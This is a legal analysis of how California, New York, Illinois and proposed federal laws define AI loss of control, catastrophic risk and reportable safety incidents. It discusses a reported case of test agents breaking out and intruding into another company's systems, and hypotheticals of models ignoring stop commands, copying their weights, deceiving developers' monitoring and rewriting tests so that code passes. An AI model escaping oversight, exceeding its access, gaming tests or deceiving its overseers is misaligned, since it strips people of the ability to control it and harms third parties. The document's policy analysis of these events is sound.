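# Defining AI Loss of Control in Law by Event Type Rather Than Casualty Count

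## What legal triggers are and what loss of control means

Loss of control over an AI system means that the people responsible for it cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most heavily trained AI models, and all three list a model "evading the control" of its developer or user among the events that can lead to a catastrophe. Lawmakers can write such a clause with an event-type definition, which applies as soon as the named event happens, whatever harm follows, or with a magnitude threshold, which limits the clause to events above a minimum number of deaths, injuries or dollars of damage.

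A simple case shows why the choice matters. A company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks and uses software tools on its own. The test environment has no route to the internet, but the agent finds a flaw in it, gets out, and logs in to another firm's computers. Engineers notice and shut it down the same day, and nobody is hurt. Is this a catastrophe, an incident that the company must report to the state, or neither?

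A similar case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover the intrusion. OpenAI then asked California to amend the law so that developers would monitor models in training or testing for a type of event, without reference to injuries: conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

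### What a definition does in a statute

A definition has no effect until another clause uses it. There it sets the trigger, which is the fact that must exist before a legal duty, power or penalty applies. In AI law, the duty is usually to plan, report, stop or pay.

A duty to plan applies before anything has gone wrong. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must publish a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. A duty to report starts when an event occurs, or when facts give the developer a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York then allows the developer 72 hours to report it. Duties to stop are rarer. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models, but Governor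 Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

A duty to pay can follow from the harm itself, as when an injured person wins damages, or from a failure to comply with another duty. Under New York's act, which takes the second approach, the attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish or report required information, makes a false statement about its risks, or departs from its own plan. The act gives injured people no new right to sue.

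How broad a definition can safely be depends on the duty it triggers. A few false alarms do little harm if a company only has to file a short report after a "loss of control". They do much more harm if the company has to switch off a product that millions of people use, so a drafter then has good reason to require more than the event itself.

### Event, magnitude, causal link and likelihood

A definition can contain up to four parts, and New York's definition of catastrophic risk contains all of them. The event is what happens, such as a model evading control. The magnitude is the size of the harm, which in New York is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The causal link is the developer's connection to the harm. Its development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to that harm. The standard of likelihood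 is a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes remote speculation.

Each part serves a different purpose. Without the magnitude, every escape would count, including the one in the opening case. Without the causal link, a developer could be held responsible for a disaster in which its model played only a trivial part. Without a standard of likelihood, the clause would cover either every harm somebody can imagine or only harm that has already happened, depending on the wording of the rest of the sentence.

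That last alternative distinguishes forecast harm, which a risk assessment identifies as possible, from realized harm, which has already happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its glossary, which defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. An agent loose on another firm's network is a hazard as soon as it gets there, even if it never damages anything.

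The New York State Senate text covers both potential and actual harm. "Catastrophic risk" is a forecast, so a developer may have to plan for a catastrophe that may never happen. A separate clause requires the developer to report actual harm resulting from the "materialization" of such a risk. The law can therefore take effect before there are 50 casualties. For planning purposes, that number measures the outcome the developer must consider. A harmless escape can bear on the forecast because it is evidence of what the next one might do if it had wider access or if engineers responded more slowly.

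### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The New York and Illinois statutes use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. The most widely endorsed definition comes from a non-legal source, the report by Bengio and colleagues. More than 100 experts helped produce it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems run "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it.

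Loss of control requires both conditions, and the agent in the opening case fails at least one. It may have been outside anyone's control for some hours, but the engineers regained control by shutting it down, at modest cost. The report's February 2026 judgment that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" should be read with that high bar in mind. It also came five months before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

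The report's glossary defines loss of control slightly differently, as systems running outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Suppose a model has copied itself onto thousands of servers, and everyone agrees that the remedy is to wipe and rebuild them all at a cost of billions. This would meet the main definition, because recovery is extremely costly, but not the glossary's, because the path to recovery is clear. A court would have to consider this difference, though researchers mostly need not.

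Other authors use a lower threshold. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This wording doesn't require the state to last, so the escaped agent would probably qualify while it was loose. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and includes the observation that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss of control event. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort cases by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. Their mildest class, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. If the opening case fits any of these classes, it is this one.

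*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's strict definition because it confines the term to catastrophic and existential cases, which call for a different kind of emergency response. The definition is sensible for a disaster plan but poorly suited to a reporting duty, because a report that falls due only once recovery is extremely costly or impossible arrives too late to prevent much harm.

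Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they give up control without any AI escaping. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without the AI gaining it, since enough disruption is sufficient. The state catastrophe definitions are narrower. "Evading" describes an action by a model, so the term does not cover gradual over-reliance.

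### Malfunction, misuse and theft

The Safety Report's glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The report lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary reliability failures, but Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has malfunctioned, and its operator can quickly correct it or turn it off. Loss of control begins when neither works any longer. Stix and colleagues note that it can start with misalignment (a system's tendency to act against its makers' intentions) or a technical fault.

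In misuse, a person who intends harm controls the model and uses it to help cause that harm. Misuse is harder to distinguish from loss of control when a person instructs a system to escape oversight, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues discuss, or when an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that is working for someone else. In the hijacking case, the attacker has taken control of the agent from the user, so someone still controls it. But the state definitions refer only to the control of the "developer or user", so an agent controlled by an attacker might well count as evading that control.

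Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Someone who steals a copy can run the model on machines outside the developer's control. In the New York State Senate text, unauthorized access to weights, or their removal, is a separate limb from loss of control, where a limb is one of the alternative conditions in a legal definition. The weights limb does not specify that the thief must be human. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. A similar act outside the laboratory could fall under both limbs, though each also requires that someone die or suffer bodily injury.

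### The laws, whom they cover and when they start

The three state laws have a similar structure. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, the statutory term for a reportable occurrence. However, New York's civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

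Governor Newsom signed California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It was the only one of the three laws in force when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. When it passed, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded its computing threshold, and Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

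New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges engaged in academic research. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, while the safety framework and an annual outside audit, which neither of the other states requires, begin a year later. The incident-reporting section has no separate later start date in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage.

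Two further texts address loss of control without defining it by a number of casualties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, classes it as a systemic risk that developers under the code must assess and mitigate. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Stix and colleagues, the Act would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control scenarios are.

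Under the enacted American definitions of catastrophic risk, in California, New York and Illinois, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" counts only if the event is tied to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Some of the reporting clauses drop this threshold. In New York and Illinois, one injury is enough to trigger reporting if loss of control caused it, and one clause, on models that deceive their developers, requires no injury.

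The agent in the opening case caused no catastrophe, and whether its developer must report the incident depends on how the agent got out. If the agent only exploited a flaw, none of the categories in the New York text applies. If it deceived the developer to defeat the developer's monitoring, the developer may have to report it, but only if the test was not designed to elicit that behaviour and the incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

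## How the casualty count and the event list combine in catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm exceeding 50 casualties or $1 billion, if that harm would arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three listed things, such as evading control. What a developer has to plan for depends on the connecting words in this definition. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists the same wording under section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code.

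### California's definition, phrase by phrase

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". On an ordinary reading, a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could anticipate it, and material if it is big enough to affect a decision. The act gives no percentage, so a developer that estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster must judge whether that is material. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, may disagree.

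The risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Under the act, deployment means making the model available to a third party, and access given mainly for evaluation does not count. The words "development" and "use" cover an escape during a company's own tests, which a definition limited to deployment would miss. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through such an escape.

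The developer's conduct need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so there may be other causes. If a runaway model cuts off a hospital's power and patients die because the hospital had neglected its backup generator, the developer's contribution could still be material. One of the act's exclusions applies when a frontier model works in combination with other software but does not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the main test, except that it concerns the model's contribution rather than the developer's conduct.

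The casualty threshold is 51 people. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties do not combine with property damage, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold. Property can be intangible, so it should include data and software. A fall in a company's share price does not count, however, because the act excludes lost equity value.

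All of the harm has to arise from a single incident, another undefined term. Suppose a model copies itself into the networks of six cities and ten people die in each. The developer could argue that the 60 deaths came from six incidents, and the state could answer that one escape led to all of them.

The definition then lists three events. The first is a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The third, evasion, is described much more briefly, with no condition about how the model evaded control, for how long, or what it did next.

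The text also does not require the evasion itself to injure anyone, only that the harm arise from an incident involving a model evading control. If engineers cut power to a district to stop a runaway model, and people died because of the outage, those deaths would arguably count.

The last two exclusions cover risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, which matters mainly for the weapons limb, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The wording leaves unclear whether the second exclusion would apply if a model escaped while a federal agency was running it. The developer might rely on the exclusion, and the state might reply that the escape was not part of the agency's lawful activity.

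### Why both the count and an event are necessary

The definition of catastrophic risk is (more than 50 people *or* more than $1 billion) *and* (weapon *or* crime *or* evasion), so a risk must meet at least one condition in each bracket. An escape with no prospect of mass harm meets neither condition in the first bracket, and a disaster in which the model did none of the listed things meets none in the second.

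A lawyer could argue from the punctuation that the event list does not limit the casualty count. In the California text, the phrase "arising from a single incident" follows "property" without a comma, and courts sometimes read a trailing phrase as limiting only the words just before it. On that reading, the event list would apply only to the $1 billion in damage, and any foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths would be catastrophic whatever the model did.

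This argument is weak because the list includes murder and assault, which are crimes against people. There would be little reason to include them if the list governed only property damage. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with a similar definition, has a comma after "property", which makes the joint reading clearer. Under either reading, a harmless escape would not be a catastrophic risk.

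Because the count measures forecast harm, a laboratory test can be enough to reveal a catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer's testers connect a model to a simulated water utility and find that it keeps running the pumps after they send the shutdown command. The test has hurt nobody, but if the testers can foresee a real utility giving the model the same access, and more than 50 people falling seriously ill as a result, the developer may already have a catastrophic risk.

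Several duties apply in California when a risk counts as catastrophic. As in New York, a large frontier developer must cover such risks in its published framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. For these employees, the Labor Code uses the same definition of catastrophic risk except that it refers to any "foundation model", so it can include a frontier developer's smaller models.

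None of these provisions makes it unlawful to create a catastrophic risk. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for the same failures as in New York. A developer that found the problem with the pumps, disclosed it and followed its framework would not break the act merely because the risk existed.

### The same definition in New York, Illinois and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The definition of catastrophic risk in the replacement, bill S8828, matches California's in the count, the three events and the exclusions. The New York State Senate text adds a separate clause that preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible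 for the harm. Developers would probably make that argument wherever a court had to decide whether a contribution was material.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same definition. The General Assembly text that contains it dates from the Senate's vote on May 21, 2026, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendment before the bill passed both chambers on May 29, so the wording should be what Governor Pritzker signed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act was modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

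The FRONTIER Act departs further from California's text. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its weapons clause adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Its evasion clause refers to "a user" of the model, which makes it a little clearer that escaping one customer's control is enough, even if the developer could still shut the model down.

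Under the federal bill, independent organisations licensed by the government would also use the definition of catastrophic risk to assess whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The risk of an escape that could hurt only a few people would not count as catastrophic in that comparison.

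The bill had not become law by late November 2026. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep more protective laws, but no new bill text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

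CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites an October 16 Politico report that Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only where there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same count from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A federal judge could order the suspension. While the count in California helps decide what a company must write about, here it would limit the government's power to stop a model, so an escape that threatened 30 lives would not be enough to block the model.

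### From "critical harm" to 50 casualties

The casualty threshold of 50 is recent. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set no number of deaths. Its definition of "critical harm" required "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes by a model under limited human oversight. The definition had no separate category for evading control, though a final category for other grave harms of comparable severity might have covered some escapes.

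In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not object to acting on forecasts, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, kept the term "critical harm" but set numerical thresholds of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a weapon or a crime that the model committed without meaningful human intervention, and the bill again did not list evading control as a separate event.

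The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, sets out that month's draft of the bill. For catastrophic risk, the draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from an incident "involving a dangerous capability". It defined a dangerous capability as a model's capacity to do any of four things, one of which was to evade control.

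| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Damage | Wording on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "mass casualties", no number | at least $500 million | no separate limb |
| Original RAISE Act (passed June 2025) | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | no separate limb |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | "Evade the control of its large developer or user" |
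| SB 53 as enacted | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Amended RAISE Act (S8828) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | "evading control of such developer or a user of such model" |

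By September the casualty count had fallen to 50. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists how amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list omits the lower count, which broadened the bill to cover, for example, a risk of 60 deaths that would not have qualified in July. The committee gave no reason for the change.

Other changes narrowed the definition. The July draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to add up the deaths in the six cities. The final act covers only "a single incident". The draft also included any capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the act covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The act also drops "dangerous capability" as a separate term. It requires an incident in which the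 model actually evades control, rather than one involving the capacity to do so, although the developer still only has to foresee that incident.

### What the evasion limb adds

A model that escapes and does great damage will often satisfy the crime limb too. If it breaks into other companies' servers, that is a cyberattack. If it takes money to rent computers, that is theft, and if it threatens an engineer to avoid a shutdown, that may be extortion. The intrusion at Hugging Face plausibly fits both the crime and evasion limbs, though it fell far short of the casualty count. In cases like these, a legislature could delete the evasion limb with very little effect.

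It matters more when the harm is an accident or the offence is missing from the list. The list omits manslaughter, arson and vandalism. It includes murder and assault, but both normally depend on a person's state of mind, and the act gives no guidance on how to apply that to a model. The wider list in the July draft covered any "serious or violent felony".

Suppose an electricity company gives a frontier model authorised control of its grid equipment. To meet a supply target, the model runs the transformers above their safe load. Engineers notice and send the stop command, but it has no effect, and $1.2 billion worth of equipment burns out. No weapon is involved, and destroying equipment is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. "Cyberattack" is a poor description because the model used access that the company had given it, although a lawyer might argue that the access ceased to be authorised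 when the engineers ordered a stop. The evasion limb covers the case without that argument, because the people in charge tried to stop the model and could not.

The crime limb is also harder to apply because it requires that there be no meaningful human oversight, and the engineers were watching throughout. It is debatable whether oversight is still "meaningful" when the overseers cannot intervene. The evasion limb does not raise this question.

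Suppose a railway uses a frontier model to set signals, and controllers check its work. The model sets one signal wrongly, the controllers miss the mistake, and two trains collide, killing 70 people. The controllers immediately shut the model down. This is the deadliest accident in these examples, and it meets the casualty count, but it falls outside the definition because none of the listed events occurred. It involved no weapon, the model committed no crime, and the controllers never lost control of it.

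An attack that people direct is harder to classify. Suppose a gang uses a model to disable hospital computers, instructing it at each step, and 55 patients die. The attack probably falls outside the crime limb because the gang supervised the model, and the gang, as the user, has not lost control of it. If the gang had first defeated the developer's safeguards, the state could still invoke the evasion limb by arguing that the model had evaded its developer, but that would stretch the word "evading" a long way. The July draft listed assisting in a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, but 55 deaths would have fallen below its casualty threshold. The FRONTIER Act's reference to cyber weapons might cover the attack.

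### Where published summaries go wrong

Wharton's *SB 53*, a guide for developers from the university's Accountable AI Lab, presents the casualty and damage count and the three events as four alternatives, any one of which is enough. Under this reading, any foreseeable escape is a catastrophic risk even if it could not hurt anyone, and so is the railway accident, in which no listed event occurs. Neither is a catastrophic risk under the statute. The guide also gives the count as "50 or more" people, when the statute requires more than 50, and leaves out the requirement that the risk be material.

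Because of this mistake, a developer that relied on the guide would have to treat every foreseeable evasion, however minor, as a catastrophic risk to assess and report on. The guide would also make the law look much broader to its critics than it is. Davis Wright Tremaine connects the casualty count to the events correctly, although its list of crimes includes fraud in place of the act's narrower theft by false pretense.

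Legislative staff made a milder mistake in the opening summaries of both committee analyses, which describe catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than a stated number of deaths or $1 billion in damage. The summaries omit serious injuries and the three events, though each analysis gives the full definition a few pages later.

Wiley's alert reproduces New York's casualty count accurately but misquotes the evasion limb, which it describes as covering a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The quoted words come from S8828's separate definition of a critical safety incident, where they limit the clause on models that deceive their developers.

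The extra words would make the limb narrower than the one New York enacted, because a developer could argue that a particular way of evading control demonstrated no increase in risk. They would also make the definition circular, because a developer would have to know whether the evasion demonstrated more catastrophic risk before deciding whether a risk was catastrophic.

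## Reporting duties that do not wait for mass harm

A frontier developer in California can have something to report long before an accident injures 50 people. SB 53 requires it to report any critical safety incident, and the definition on Counsel Stack has four limbs:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
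- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

### What each limb requires

One injury is enough to meet the loss-of-control limb, and it does not have to be serious. The catastrophe definition counts only "serious injury", but this limb says "bodily injury", so a sprained wrist should qualify. Property damage does not count, so the limb would not apply if a runaway model destroyed $900 million worth of factory equipment without injuring anyone.

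The limb on materialized catastrophic risk fills part of that gap. It would cover the runaway grid model described earlier, which burned out $1.2 billion of transformers and injured nobody. It probably does not cover near misses. Suppose a model escapes in a way that could have killed 200 people, but engineers act quickly and limit the loss to $10 million. The developer can argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized because the deaths did not occur.

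Only the deception limb requires no harm, but it is narrow in other ways. The model must deceive its frontier developer, so fooling a customer is not enough. Deception during a test is exempt only if the test was designed to elicit it, so falsifying logs during a coding test could still qualify. The deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, which means the threshold of 50 casualties still matters as a forecast. The act sets no baseline for the increase, so a developer that already rates its model as very dangerous could argue that one more deception adds little risk and need not be reported.

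The reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce an anonymized summary every year. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

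The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and an escape usually becomes one only after it has injured somebody. If a developer discovers that its model has taken over a hospital's infusion pumps, and the developer expects patients to die within hours, the rule still does not apply until the first patient is injured, unless the model also deceived the developer. The rule would not require the developer to call the hospital, though a responsible company would do so immediately.

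### How the injury requirement entered SB 53

According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the July 2025 draft required companies to disclose theft or unauthorized modification of a model's weights that could lead to safety risks, and a change on September 5 limited this duty to cases of injury or death. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change more broadly in its September analysis, as reducing "certain categories" of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The injury requirement for loss-of-control incidents may have been added in the same round, but the committee did not name the categories, and the newspaper documented the change only for weights.

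Legislators made these edits quickly and late in the process. The bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 29 with one set of amendments, and by September 5 it had dozens more deletions and additions. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September 11 hearing, the chair says the bill had come back to her committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate passed it on September 13.

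Nobody has publicly identified who asked for the injury requirement. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that the September changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had talked with TechNet, an industry trade group, and Anthropic had provided technical assistance. Less than two weeks later, Wiener could not recall many details, and his office said it was "unable to answer these questions" about who had made which edits.

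The San Francisco Public Press then requested legislative records, according to its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organizations had sent to other committees, but withheld direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill. It listed TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill was amended. Any of them could have sought the change, but opposition to a bill is poor evidence of who rewrote one clause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity,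 but he was explaining the limits on whistleblower protection, not the definition of an incident.

The argument against the change is easier to document. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that somebody with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, said removing a model's weights should be a "huge red flag" and could itself signal a loss of control. On their account, the injury comes after the theft, perhaps months later, when a report can do little to prevent it.

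An employee may be able to report a danger before the company has to, because the act's whistleblower protection for safety staff depends on catastrophic risk, which is a forecast of harm. A table in the San Francisco Public Press article overstates the law's limits by marking it as giving no protection before harm occurs, though the article's text allows for the prediction of a catastrophe. This provision protects an engineer who sees a harmless escape, reasonably concludes that the next one could kill hundreds, and reports this to the attorney general, but not one who thinks the next escape could kill ten.

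### From New York's risk test to "loss of control" alone

New York's original RAISE Act used a test that avoided this problem. According to the San Francisco Public Press, an incident was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", the act's term for mass casualties or damage. The act anticipated incidents such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model, and the loss of human control. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor said it could cover "events that haven't yet led to harm".

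Under that test, an event matters for what it reveals about future danger, but the requirement of "demonstrable evidence" is hard to apply. A harmless escape shows that a model can get out. Whether it also shows a higher risk of 100 casualties depends on what the model could have reached and what it could have done there, so two engineers looking at the same logs could disagree in good faith.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have allowed some penalties without an injury, where a model posed "an imminent risk to public safety", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offense and 30% for later ones.

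New York dropped its test in the version of the act that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, which requires a death or bodily injury for both loss of control and stolen weights, as California's SB 53 does. Illinois uses the same one-injury test for loss of control. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political action committee that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped fund, had lobbied Hochul to align New York's act with SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper reported in December 2025 that the act's sponsors had preserved its stronger accountability provisions, but that is not true of the incident definition. New York's 72-hour deadline is still much shorter than California's.

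Recent proposals in Congress again omit the injury requirement. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the part of that 269-page draft on overseeing frontier models.

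The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives keeps California's four reporting categories but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is reportable, and the control category reads, in full, "Loss of control of such model". The bill does not define that phrase or set a minimum duration or severity. It exempts tests from the deception category but not from this one.

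A model that ignores a stop command for ten seconds in a laboratory might therefore count. Hardly anything would count if a court borrowed the strict definition in Bengio and colleagues' report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The bill lets the Commerce Department set the format and procedure for reports but gives it no express power to decide what counts. The bill does close the gap in California's 24-hour rule. A critical safety incident would occur as soon as the developer lost control of the model in the infusion pumps, so the developer would have to alert law enforcement before any patient was injured.

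The bill might override state reporting duties, because its bar on "new substantive obligations" covers reports of "loss of control over a deployed model". It is unclear whether "new" exempts duties already in force, such as those in California's SB 53. SB 53 itself allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

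### The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing operational rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

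These are only examples, so the definition covers much more. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to repair a program, and it rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The assistant is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended, even though the user could stop it at any time. Loss of control ordinarily means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, but this definition depends on the system's goal instead.

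The bill requires reports of any "covered incident", which includes a loss-of-control scenario and three other events. Two of those three require no injury: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It would cover the railway collision described earlier, in which 70 people died but the controllers never lost control of the model.

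None of these events counts if it occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption could exclude the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which the bill's sponsors cite as a reason to pass it, because OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The government could reply that no one had set up a test on another company's servers, and that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". The government's argument seems better, but the text does not rule out OpenAI's. The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, which may explain why it does not address the question.

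Moran had introduced his own bill a month earlier, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which covers attempts as well as successes. It would require developers to report behavior indicating that a model "is attempting to evade human oversight", resist shutdown, deceive its operators or gain unauthorized access to systems. They would also have to report thefts of model weights and attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success.

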